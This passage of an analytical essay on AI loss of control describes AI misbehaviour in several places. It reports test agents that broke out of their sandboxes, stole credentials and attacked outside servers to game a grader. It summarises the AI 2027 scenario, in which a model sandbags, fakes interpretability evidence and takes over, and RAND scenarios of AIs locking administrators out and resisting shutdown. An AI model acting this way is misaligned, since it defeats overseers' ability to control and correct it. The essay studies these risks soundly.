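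| OpenAI's research cluster, 13–19 July | The same test, still running | Administrator access; cloud credentials |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Misconfigured tests of hacking skill | Access to three organisations' systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | A route to the live internet | Unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | A sandbox with a gap in it; no automatic stop after the alert | Contact with an outside chatbot |

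The middle column lists no decisions about anything important outside the test. OpenAI did not ask its agents to run Hugging Face's servers or OpenAI's own cluster, and no manager was approving the agents' proposals out of habit. In Kokotajlo's terms, there was no decision handoff. Even a trust handoff is doubtful, because OpenAI built the sandboxes so that it would not have to rely on the agents' good behaviour.

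OpenAI let its agents choose their own methods, and an agent that works unsupervised for days makes thousands of such decisions. Someone who thinks delegation is necessary might count this as delegation. But those decisions mattered to the outside world only once the agents had left the sandbox, which OpenAI never meant to allow. Calling them delegation is as much too broad a use of the word as calling an unsecured credential a handover. An institution could keep every important decision with people and still leave its agents unwatched, as OpenAI in effect did.

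Under the counterfactual test, then, there is no consequential delegation to remove, but removing the generous access and lax supervision could have made a difference. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI had by then improved the system with hindsight. California goes further, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bengio and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the industry in the month of the attack, writing that existing methods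 could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

But OpenAI could not have withheld everything the agents used. On 9 July one of them took control of a sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing company, and the sandbox later served as a base for further attacks. A customer had left it open to anyone on the internet, according to Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna (quoted in Willison, 2026). That customer and whoever exposed the Hugging Face credentials gave the whole world access without meaning to, like the hypothetical power company engineer who leaves the grid credentials in a configuration file.

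The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service and in Hugging Face's systems. This is the affair's best evidence that AI systems "can gain" access, in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Unlike a stray credential, which a company can delete, an unknown flaw cannot be fixed until the company learns of it. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair such flaws first.

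### Still on their developers' computers

None of these incidents was catastrophic or irreversible. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, OpenAI did not lose control in July, because it had a clear way to regain it by stopping the runs. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI uses the term more loosely, for cases in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. By that definition, OpenAI probably did lose control during the days when agents moved around its cluster unnoticed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had that episode in mind when he told the newspaper's summit in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening.

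The July agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, because the models that chose their commands ran there, even though the commands ran on other people's machines. Early on 12 July many runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended together, and they think the agents' failure to learn anything useful about the grader contributed to the drop in activity. Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares' story, would have carried on after losing such runs because it had its own computers.

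To get free of its developer in that way, a model would have to copy itself onto machines that the developer does not control. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on simplified tests of the skills this requires rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute set the models these tasks, and found no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself spontaneously. It tested models released up to October 2025, so its results do not cover the models behind the July attack.

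IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like July's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. One of the July investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. These are forecasts, and people have already begun to suspect rogue AI where there is none. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, but the evidence pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

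### Nineteen studies of older models

Before these incidents, most of the evidence on whether AI systems would try to escape control came from experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) assessed 19 such studies in October, considering eight properties that would help a system take control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (carrying the wrong goal into new situations), persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well by unintended means), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Three of its authors independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold in real use.

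They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence, not a probability, and it means that some studies support the concern but have serious weaknesses. They gave six of the eight properties the same grade, and strategic deception had the broadest support. The two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results, so they rated that property "speculative". They rated situational awareness "weakly implausible". No study did well on the third criterion, because the experiments took place in artificial settings.

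Uuk and colleagues could not confirm that reward hacking emerges under natural conditions. The July attack is some evidence that it does, because OpenAI's agents cheated at a real company's expense without anyone prompting them to, although this happened during a test rather than in ordinary use. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and those in the attack were about a year newer. Its eight properties do not include skill at breaking into computers, which the July agents needed more than almost anything else.

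Uuk and colleagues leave out passive loss of control and delegated control, two routes that matter a great deal here. They take the category of delegated control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It describes a system that does whatever it believes people would approve of, without waiting for instructions. Yampolskiy holds that handing all decisions to such a system would itself be a loss of control. This is close to the view that the handover is the catastrophe, which Uuk and colleagues set aside without testing.

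The verdict therefore applies only to AI systems that seek power on their own initiative. "Weakly plausible" is weak support for the view that AI is dangerous only where people delegate decisions to it, because the low grade mostly reflects how artificial the experiments were, and the review did not grade the delegated route for comparison. The review also does not examine how the two routes combine. For example, an AI adviser skilled at deception would not need stolen credentials if the dispatcher at the power company already approved everything it proposed.

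## The AI 2027 scenario, in which AI research is handed over first

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a deceptive AI system gets most of its power from people who willingly hand it over. The company that built the system does this first, by letting AI do more and more of its AI research. Governments, armies and factories follow. The story splits into two endings at a committee vote in October 2027, and in one of them the AIs kill everyone. The authors call much of it guesswork, especially after 2026, and think the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster.

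### Inside OpenBrain

The company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, are fictional. By early 2026 OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 to help with AI research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without the model. A year later Agent-2 triples the pace, and each researcher now manages a team of AIs. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into servers, copy itself there and evade detection. OpenBrain keeps it for research instead of releasing it.

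In March 2027, Agent-3 codes better than the best human programmer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By June, most of the staff can no longer contribute anything useful. A few are still better than the AIs at judging which experiments are worth running, and research would go at half the speed without them. Executives also begin to take Agent-3's advice on allocating resources and managing the government.

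OpenBrain's leaders hand research over to AI in small steps rather than at a single meeting, taking each step because it keeps them ahead of their competitors. In January 2027, the only people who know what Agent-2 can do are about 200 employees, 50 government officials, and the Chinese spies who steal it the following month.

Agent-4 arrives in September. Its 300,000 copies think about 50 times faster than people and make a year's algorithmic progress every week. It handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, because it is better at hacking than anyone else, and it starts to design its successor, Agent-5. But Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in narrow areas. Its goals are to succeed and to advance AI research, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company's written rules.

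Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been using part of its intelligence to do them badly. Worried researchers write a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the New York Times. The government then sets up a joint committee with the company, and the committee's ten voting members must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

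### Two endings from one vote

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, since DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 finishes building Agent-5, which wins the committee's trust with faked evidence, including a tool for reading its thoughts. The tool passes every test but falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. By 2028 Agent-5 advises most senior officials and persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same claim about America in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AIs run factories that soon make a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which a joint successor replaces them. The successor secretly serves the AIs, and in 2030 it releases biological weapons.

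In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in dozens of outside experts, and questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but it reasons in readable English. OpenBrain uses it to work out how to train an aligned model, and by April 2028 successive aligned models have led to the superintelligent Safer-4. People survive and grow rich, though a small committee controls the AIs.

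| What people hand over | Who decides | Who knows | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, 2026 to mid-2027 | OpenBrain's executives | About 250 people know its full extent | Leads to Agent-4 | Leads to Agent-4, then passes to weaker, readable models |
| Security and strategic advice, by September 2027 | OpenBrain's executives | The same small circle | Agent-4 helps to guard the network it runs on | OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down |
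| Design of the next system, from September 2027 | The executives, then the committee | The public, in outline, after the leak | Agent-5 is loyal to Agent-4 | Each aligned model helps to build the next |
| Advice to government, from late 2027 | The committee and individual officials | Officials with access | Agent-5 learns the government's secrets and steers it | Safer-3 and Safer-4 advise the President |
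| Weapons and factories, 2028 | Both governments, military leaders and investors | Everyone | The AIs gain the means to do without people | An obedient AI has much the same means |

The last two rows are nearly the same in both endings. AI advises the President, directs the factories and designs the weapons whether or not humanity survives. The endings differ in the character of the AI that receives these powers, which depends on which system OpenBrain lets design the next one. But the authors wrote both endings, and the happy one depends on their assumption that Safer-2's training succeeds. The comparison therefore shows their view clearly but isn't independent evidence for it.

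### Removing one handover at a time

If people had kept doing AI research themselves, there would be no Agent-4 in 2027. In June of that year, OpenBrain makes about a year's algorithmic progress every month, so researchers working without AI would need years to get from Agent-3 to superintelligence. They would also understand more of what they had built. But OpenBrain couldn't gain this time by holding back alone, because DeepCent has the stolen Agent-2 and is automating its own research. Both companies would have to stop automating research, or OpenBrain would have had to stop before it built Agent-2.

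Taking cybersecurity away from Agent-4 would help much less. Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that Agent-4 does most of its disloyal research openly, because research on making Agent-5 obey Agent-4 looks much like research on making Agent-5 obey the rules. They think Agent-4 could probably hide the rest by finding flaws in the servers and controlling what the staff see on their screens. Human guards would have a better chance of catching it, but they could still miss it.

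Taking the design of Agent-5 away from Agent-4 changes the outcome, and this is roughly what the slowdown committee does. But this is the weakest part of the story. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre because someone would eventually notice, and because people will go on trusting it with more if it keeps up appearances. That is a good reason to stay until the committee votes to slow down and investigate. After the vote, Agent-4 can expect retraining or shutdown and has much less to lose by escaping, yet it mostly sticks to its assigned tasks. OpenBrain's safety team had judged that even Agent-2 might survive on its own outside, and Agent-4 is far more capable.

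The authors admit they could be wrong about escape and list reasons a misaligned AI might attempt it. For instance, it might find aligning a successor too difficult, and copies outside the data centre could act without waiting for human approval. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 give another reason for doubt. They broke out of their sandboxes over a test score and showed no sign of weighing what they might gain by behaving well. A system as calculating as Agent-4 may be more patient, but the slowdown ending depends on it staying patient even after waiting no longer benefits it.

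Agent-4 accepts handovers because they are the easiest way for it to gain power. Humans could remove that option by refusing to hand over decisions. Whether this would prevent a takeover depends on what Agent-4 could do without the handovers.

### Private handover without the public ones, and the reverse

Suppose OpenBrain hands over as much as it does in the race ending, but no government, army or manufacturer gives Agent-5 any role. In the story, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at once in December 2027. It holds back because people could probably still shut it down, and it prefers to let them entrench it. Without officials and generals to entrench it, Agent-5 would have to go on hiding, or find its own money, machines and helpers as the systems in Bostrom's and Karnofsky's stories do. It would start from a much stronger position than those systems, with 400,000 copies running on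 computers that OpenBrain pays for. It is arguable whether people would already have lost control. They could cut the power, but any evidence that might lead them to do so would pass through a monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed.

Kokotajlo's post *Types of Handoff to AIs* places the race ending's point of no return around September 2027, before any government has handed over much. In *AI 2027* itself, December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which people have a plausible chance. The later date fits better, since the committee in the slowdown ending can still shut Agent-4 down in October. But by December in the race ending, Agent-5 has the committee's permission to lobby the government and help the military, so some public handovers come before the last chance has gone. Without them, people might well still lose control, but the extinction of 2030 would be slower and much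 less certain.

It would also be hard to remove the public handovers from the scenario while keeping Agent-5, because Agent-5 persuades people to make them. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 lacked the superhuman persuasion Bostrom describes and were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because most of the people it lobbies already believe that it is safe and that China is close behind.

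If people did OpenBrain's research instead, but ministries, armies and factories still gave AI the same roles as in the scenario, the systems available would be more like Agent-2, which AI 2027 describes as mostly aligned, or, later, Agent-3, which flatters people and hides its failures but does not plot against anyone. Officials would get some bad advice and might lose the habit of deciding for themselves, which is the passive kind of loss of control. No takeover would follow at this stage, because no system would be attempting one. If slower research eventually produced something like Agent-4, however, that system would find weapons and robot factories already under AI control and could act much sooner than the story's Agent-5.

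The private handover therefore contributes most to the loss of control in *AI 2027*. It produces a capable, scheming AI, and the public handovers make that AI's success faster and more certain.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

The story also helps explain why Kokotajlo's group expects leaders to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. *Types of Handoff to AIs* argues that trust will come too early because companies and politicians will accept very high risks. They will approve automating AI research and using AI in the military without evidence that rules out the systems being schemers. Some may do so knowingly. A leader who sees an arms race turning into a world war might think it less risky to trust the AIs than the people. Two governments that distrust each other might also want AIs to enforce a treaty between them.

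The group thinks decisions will come too late because leaders will insist on keeping a human in the loop long after people have become mostly a hindrance. Meanwhile, problems that AI could solve faster would wait for human committees. The slowdown ending has a mild version of this delay, in which Safer-4 could take over but people still argue about what it should do.

One commenter disagreed that people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs, arguing that it might be right to hand it over even with a serious chance that the systems are scheming, if every alternative is worse. The author replied that this should not become normal just because it is likely to happen, but conceded that their disagreement was small. The commenter also thought that handing over all decisions would go well only if the AIs had good judgment on questions whose answers are hard to check, such as a company's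 safety strategy, and were really trying to get them right. The commenter expected failures here to be a bigger obstacle than power-seeking. If so, an honest and obedient AI could still make poor decisions, and leaders who kept making the decisions themselves might not be late in handing them over.

Onni, who objected to treating a handoff as a dated event, also doubted that anyone would ever make a choice that felt like handing over trust. In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders never make such a choice. They approve a better coding model, then a better security system, and by September they depend on Agent-4. A warning against handing over trust too early is hard to act on if the handover doesn't happen on a particular day.

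The two halves of the prediction are also in tension. Keeping decisions with people is wasteful only if the AIs deserve trust, and the group expects people to trust them before knowing whether they do. In the race ending, the need for human approval is one of the few things that slow Agent-5 down. Anyone who accepts the first half should want leaders to make decisions slowly until somebody can tell trustworthy AIs from untrustworthy ones.

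### How much research AI does now

Real companies have started on the first handover. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure. The company's Risk Report of August 2026, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), puts the share only at a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. These figures don't measure who decides what the code should do.

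Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to that. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and no measured area had reached AL5.

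When Claude leads a task in this sense, someone at Anthropic has still chosen the task and written the prompt, whereas an AL5 system would find the problem, solve it and put the solution into use by itself. Anthropic also produced the figures itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that relying on AI to judge AI-generated work carries a risk.

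Research has sped up less than AI's share of the work might suggest. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues had imagined a 50% speed-up in early 2026 and a doubling by January 2027, so the real speed-up is not obviously behind the one in the scenario. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because staff cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it.

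That bottleneck creates pressure to hand over the checking as well. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 of them to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, so people see about one in every one to two million transcripts through this channel. In the scenario, OpenBrain relies on a similar arrangement, in which Agent-3 reads everything Agent-4 writes and reports to the staff, and which works only as long as the monitors are honest and capable enough to notice problems.

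AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely, so the absence of full automation should not be reassuring. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR doubts that staff surveys give well-calibrated answers and objects that the company's argument overlooks how large this acceleration could be. In the *AI 2027* scenario, for example, OpenBrain still needs its best people in June 2027, but its algorithms are already improving ten times faster than they would without AI.

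### Whose choice it is

The most important handover in the story is made by OpenBrain's executives rather than by society, and a few dozen officials know about it. The committee that reconsiders it has only ten votes. Britain's AI Safety Institute has an agreement to see new models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release to customers, so the institute never learns what the company is running internally. Congress and the public find out from a newspaper.

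This kind of internal deployment is still delegation by an institution, so the race ending is consistent with the view that no AI catastrophe can happen unless people first hand something over. It is harder to reconcile with the view that societies are safe as long as they keep AI away from armies, power grids and government, because OpenBrain builds Agent-4 before the public is asked about any of these. By the time people decide whether to give AI these public roles, the AI is helping to argue for it.

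In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the executive branch is practically the only body that could stop it. The President chooses not to. That is a public choice of a sort, since an elected government makes it. But the choice is poorly informed if officials rely on the company to tell them what its AI can do, and voters cannot judge it while they do not know about it.

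The public knows more about the automation of AI research than it does in the AI 2027 story, mainly because some companies have chosen to disclose information. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. It also warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic, as quoted by The Decoder, describes a future in which AI fully improves itself and rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". A company that stopped publishing its figures could move towards that future without outsiders knowing how far it had got.

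## Electricity grids and other infrastructure

Almost every discussion of what people should not let AI control mentions electricity grids, but some writers think AI already controls them. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Roman Yampolskiy as saying that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines", and his examples include power plants, nuclear reactors and the electric grid. He argued that people cannot meaningfully control such processes because they react too slowly and cannot keep thousands of variables in mind. If he was right, AI has been running grids for at least nine years without a catastrophe, and a rule against handing them over would come too late.

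### How a grid runs

A grid stores little of the electricity it carries, so power stations must generate almost exactly what customers use at each moment. When they generate too little, their turbines slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 cycles a second in Europe or 60 in North America. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse.

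Operators forecast the next day's demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Dispatch software then finds the cheapest combination of power stations that would meet the forecast without overloading any line. It repeats this calculation throughout the day, in many places every five minutes. In between, another program adjusts some power stations every few seconds to keep the frequency steady.

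Faults leave much less time. When a tree touches a power line, a protective relay detects the abnormal current and trips a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line within a fraction of a second. If the frequency keeps dropping, other relays cut off whole districts to save the rest of the grid. Control room operators watch this, approve repairs, and decide how to respond to events that the automatic systems do not cover.

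Most of this automation is older than modern AI. Engineers were protecting lines with relays early in the twentieth century, and computers have helped with dispatch since about the 1960s. Machine learning is best established in forecasting. A bad forecast can be expensive and may leave the grid short of power, but the forecasting model doesn't operate any equipment.

Infrastructure operators are now starting to use general-purpose systems such as large language models too. In *SoK*, a review of 226 sources on AI and infrastructure security, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations are adopting these systems faster than they are learning to check them. Some of this use is "shadow AI", in which employees consult a chatbot or another AI tool without approval or any record. An engineer who asks a public chatbot how to clear a fault has let it influence the grid without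 any decision by the company to allow this.

### Fixed automation and open-ended systems

Yampolskiy is right that machines make grid decisions that nobody has time to review. A short circuit would do its damage before a dispatcher could read a message about it. But the relay that trips the circuit breaker only compares a measurement with a limit that an engineer chose. If the breaker sticks, the relay can only trigger a backup that engineers have already installed, and cannot devise another way to disconnect the line.

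Dispatch software is closer to what he describes, because it handles thousands of variables better than any person could. But people specify what it should minimise and which limits it must respect, and it chooses only how much power each station produces. It can fail badly if somebody enters a wrong limit, but it has no way to identify the control-room staff as an obstacle.

The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Conn also interviewed, drew a similar distinction with the example of a walking robot. Its operator has decided to let the machine choose where each foot lands. Greene found it much harder to see how anyone could delegate something to a flexible, open-ended system "without delegating everything". A manager who asks such a system to keep the power on through a storm leaves unsaid a great deal that he takes for granted, such as that it shouldn't cut off the hospital or break into a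 neighbouring company's network to get a better forecast.

Some systems fall in between. A neural network that adjusts voltages may control only a few settings, but nobody wrote the rule it uses to change them. Although its operators may not know what it will do in unusual conditions, they can work out the worst combination of settings it could choose.

Yampolskiy's claim therefore largely holds for automation, but it is largely false for AI systems that make their own plans. A century of experience with relays provides little evidence about whether a grid would be safe under such a system's control. It does show that a person cannot approve every action on a grid, so a rule against giving AI control of grids has to specify which kinds of machine it covers.

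### Authority that nobody can use

Thapa and colleagues write that even when a person has the final say, "nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during incidents". They give four reasons. Operators may trust the AI too much. The AI may pursue its stated objective in a way that defeats the operators' purpose. It may have learnt an objective that matches the intended one only in normal conditions. It may also act faster than anyone can check.

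In one hypothetical case, a transmission company uses an AI assistant from an outside vendor to sort incidents and advise its operators. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes about the grid's layout, and an attacker tampers with one of these sources. Later, during an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, short of time and tired of alerts, accepts it because it looks consistent with procedure. The switching puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same bad information, which delays recovery.

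The assistant in this example never had permission to operate switches, so there was none to remove. The operator had, less visibly, handed over his judgement about which actions were safe, and he did so under pressure, not because of a policy. An independent check, such as a conventional simulation of the grid's response, might have prevented his mistake.

The example is hypothetical, and the evidence behind it is thin in places. Only 40 of the sources in the review address who has control, and 23 address how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on spreading failures is sparse. They also say that physical failures spread over hours, which gives operators time to respond, whereas AI could spread failures at the speed of software. The difference is less clear than they suggest, because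 the final cascade of the August 2003 blackout, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, took only minutes without any involvement of AI.

The hour or so before that cascade is more relevant. Alarm software had failed in an Ohio utility's control room, and the operators did not realise how many lines they were losing. They had full authority over their part of the grid but couldn't use it properly because they did not know what was happening.

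### Control as a loop

Safety engineers can analyse failures of this kind with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to systems that contain AI. STPA describes control as a loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives information back. The controller chooses each command using its understanding of how the process works, and control fails if any part of the loop fails.

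Commands can be unsafe in four ways. In a grid control room, a dispatcher might fail to cut off a district when the frequency is collapsing, disconnect a line that the grid needs, give the right command too late, or lift a restriction too soon or too late. All of these can happen while every component works as designed, so checking the components one by one is not enough.

Barrett and colleagues then ask what AI could do to each part of the loop. The people in charge may misunderstand what the AI is trying to achieve, underestimate what it can do, or overestimate it and rely on it for a job it cannot do. If the AI acts much faster than they can, they have to act on predictions about it, which may be poor, instead of waiting for information. An AI with its own goals might reject a command by claiming that the sender is an imposter.

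An AI without bad goals might still refuse a command if it understands the purpose of the whole system better than its controller does and sees that obeying would create a hazard. On a grid, it might refuse to reconnect a damaged line. It could be right, but the dispatcher would then have a system that obeys only when it agrees, and in an emergency he might be unable to tell whether its refusal was sound.

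Analysts using STPA also check whether the person with authority can exercise it. A company may have a clear rule that the dispatcher decides, but the rule achieves nothing unless his commands arrive in time and have the effect he intends, and the information he receives is true. The method also covers gradual decline. After years without an accident, staff may grow complacent, and their understanding of the equipment may be out of date. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find such weaknesses before an event exposes several at once. They also note that an organisation can become so dependent on an AI that nobody is willing to switch it off.

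The paper covers only the simplest arrangement, in which people control a process that contains AI. It leaves out AI that acts as the controller and AI that assists a human controller, the two arrangements that matter most on a grid. Its only worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. The analysis helps engineers find ways control might fail, but it doesn't indicate how likely any of them is.

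### Blackouts to balance the grid

*Not Just Superintelligence* (2025), by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, uses short near-future scenarios to explore what could happen once people deliberately deploy AI in critical systems.

In one blackout scenario, American utilities hand much of the control of the grid to increasingly powerful AI systems, which turn out to be optimising for the wrong target. The AIs impose blackouts to balance the grid, and as the benefits shrink, they make the blackouts longer and more frequent. Frightened customers buy batteries, and charging these raises demand. The AIs respond by taking control of generation at power plants and holding back battery production. By 2028, some AIs block human intervention entirely. The AIs also treat military bases as inefficient users, and China threatens to intervene. Countries eventually remove AI from their infrastructure,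 but public services deteriorate as they do so.

In Kalra and Boudreaux's story, the utilities had delegated the decision to cut customers off. Without that delegation, the first blackouts would not happen, and neither would the panic or the rush to buy batteries. The AIs in the story have no hidden plan to seize power, but AIs can break into systems without one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were only trying to pass a test. A more capable system with the same target as the AIs in the story might therefore break into a grid that people had kept from it, and so not need the delegation.

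The later events depend less on what the utilities chose. A utility does not own battery factories, so it could not have put an AI in charge of one. Either the factories had handed over control separately or the AIs took it. No utility would knowingly authorise a system to shut out the utility's own engineers, either. The loss of control is therefore passive at first and becomes active when the system starts to resist its owners.

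The least convincing part of the scenario is how long the utilities wait to act. Disconnecting customers is an easy way to balance a grid, and a badly designed system might well learn to do it, but dispatch software already heavily penalizes leaving customers without power so that it does this only as a last resort. Blackouts are also about the most noticeable mistake an electricity company can make. The scenario works only if the utilities leave the AIs in charge through a series of worsening blackouts, or find that they can no longer remove the AIs.

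### A security system that locks out its owners

In another scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, a cybersecurity product greatly reduces the number of incidents, and by 2027 organisations in many sectors have installed it. In 2028 it begins to pursue "perfect security". It treats delays by human staff as a risk, locks administrators out and restricts access to systems. When people try to shut it down, it treats this as an attack and revokes more of their privileges. Hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow drastically.

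In this scenario, organisations bought an AI tool to protect their computers, an ordinary purchase that no minister or voter would expect to decide on. Nobody put AI in charge of a hospital or a port. But a security tool needs the power to disable accounts and isolate machines in case it has to stop an intruder, and whoever can disable any account can also decide who runs the organisation's systems.

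If the organisations had kept some administrator accounts that the tool could not access, their staff could probably have overridden it on the first day. A sufficiently skilled AI might have taken over those accounts too, as the July agents did when they gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster. But it would have had to break into each organisation separately, whereas in the scenario the customers had already installed the tool themselves. Delegation therefore explains most of the disaster's scale, even if a capable system could have caused a smaller one without it.

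Thapa and colleagues identify the same danger when many infrastructure companies use the same model or supplier, since a single fault can then affect them all at once. A similar failure happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, but the software did not interfere with the repairs.

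People regain control slowly in the lockout scenario. They take systems offline, but the AI has embedded itself in firmware, the basic software inside each machine, and in the backups needed to restore systems. There are too few staff, and they cannot access their records. The United States has to ask for foreign aid. Neither scenario ends in a permanent loss of control, but many people could die before people regain it if hospitals stopped working.

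### An attack on a grid that nobody handed over

A utility that refused to install any AI could still face an AI attack from outside. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim autonomous cyber-weapons at electricity, fuel and water supplies, for two reasons. Threatening to cut these off gives a state leverage over its enemies. A weapon that could also retaliate without orders would deter enemies from trying to win by killing the state's leaders or cutting it off from the internet. Smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons might find such a deterrent especially attractive. Dubber and Lazar think these incentives will push states to deploy such weapons before testing them fully.

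The utility has delegated nothing in this case, so it has no delegation to remove. Delegation was still necessary for the autonomous attack, but it was done by the state that built the weapon and let it choose targets and timing. The customers who lost power had no say in that decision, and their own government's caution did not protect them. The state might also lose control of its weapon. A system meant to act after its owners stop communicating cannot wait for their permission, and they may be unable to call it back.

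When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind. They thought AI tools could already help with most stages of an attack. The hardest remaining problem was getting a system to decide for itself what to do next in an unfamiliar and untidy network. The July 2026 attack suggests that AI agents have since improved at this, because hundreds of them kept up an intrusion for days without human direction. But they attacked ordinary servers, and Thapa and colleagues point out that techniques from office networks work against industrial equipment only if the attacker also understands the physical process and the particular site.

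A grid attack would also have to be enormous to count as a catastrophe. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that people using AI to cause $100 billion of damage would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. The paper covers attacks that destroy important equipment and attacks that start and sustain a cascading blackout. It finds no single narrow technical obstacle in either case, so progress in one skill alone would probably not make such an attack possible. The estimate concerns human attackers, but a rogue AI would face the same grid and repair crews.

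### Managing without the AI

The oldest safeguard is the ability to run equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within hours, although the companies' control systems remained damaged for much longer. Dubber and Lazar recommend this kind of non-digital backup, along with research on defences against rogue cyber agents and efforts to stop such weapons from spreading.

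Manual fallback works however the AI got in. It would help the utilities in the blackout scenario, the hospitals in the lockout scenario, and a company that had never bought any AI. People who have to respond to an AI attack may reach a similar view. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises in which RAND presented participants with a "robot insurgency", where AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power. The participants' priorities included tougher infrastructure, rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, and a detailed response plan made before the crisis.

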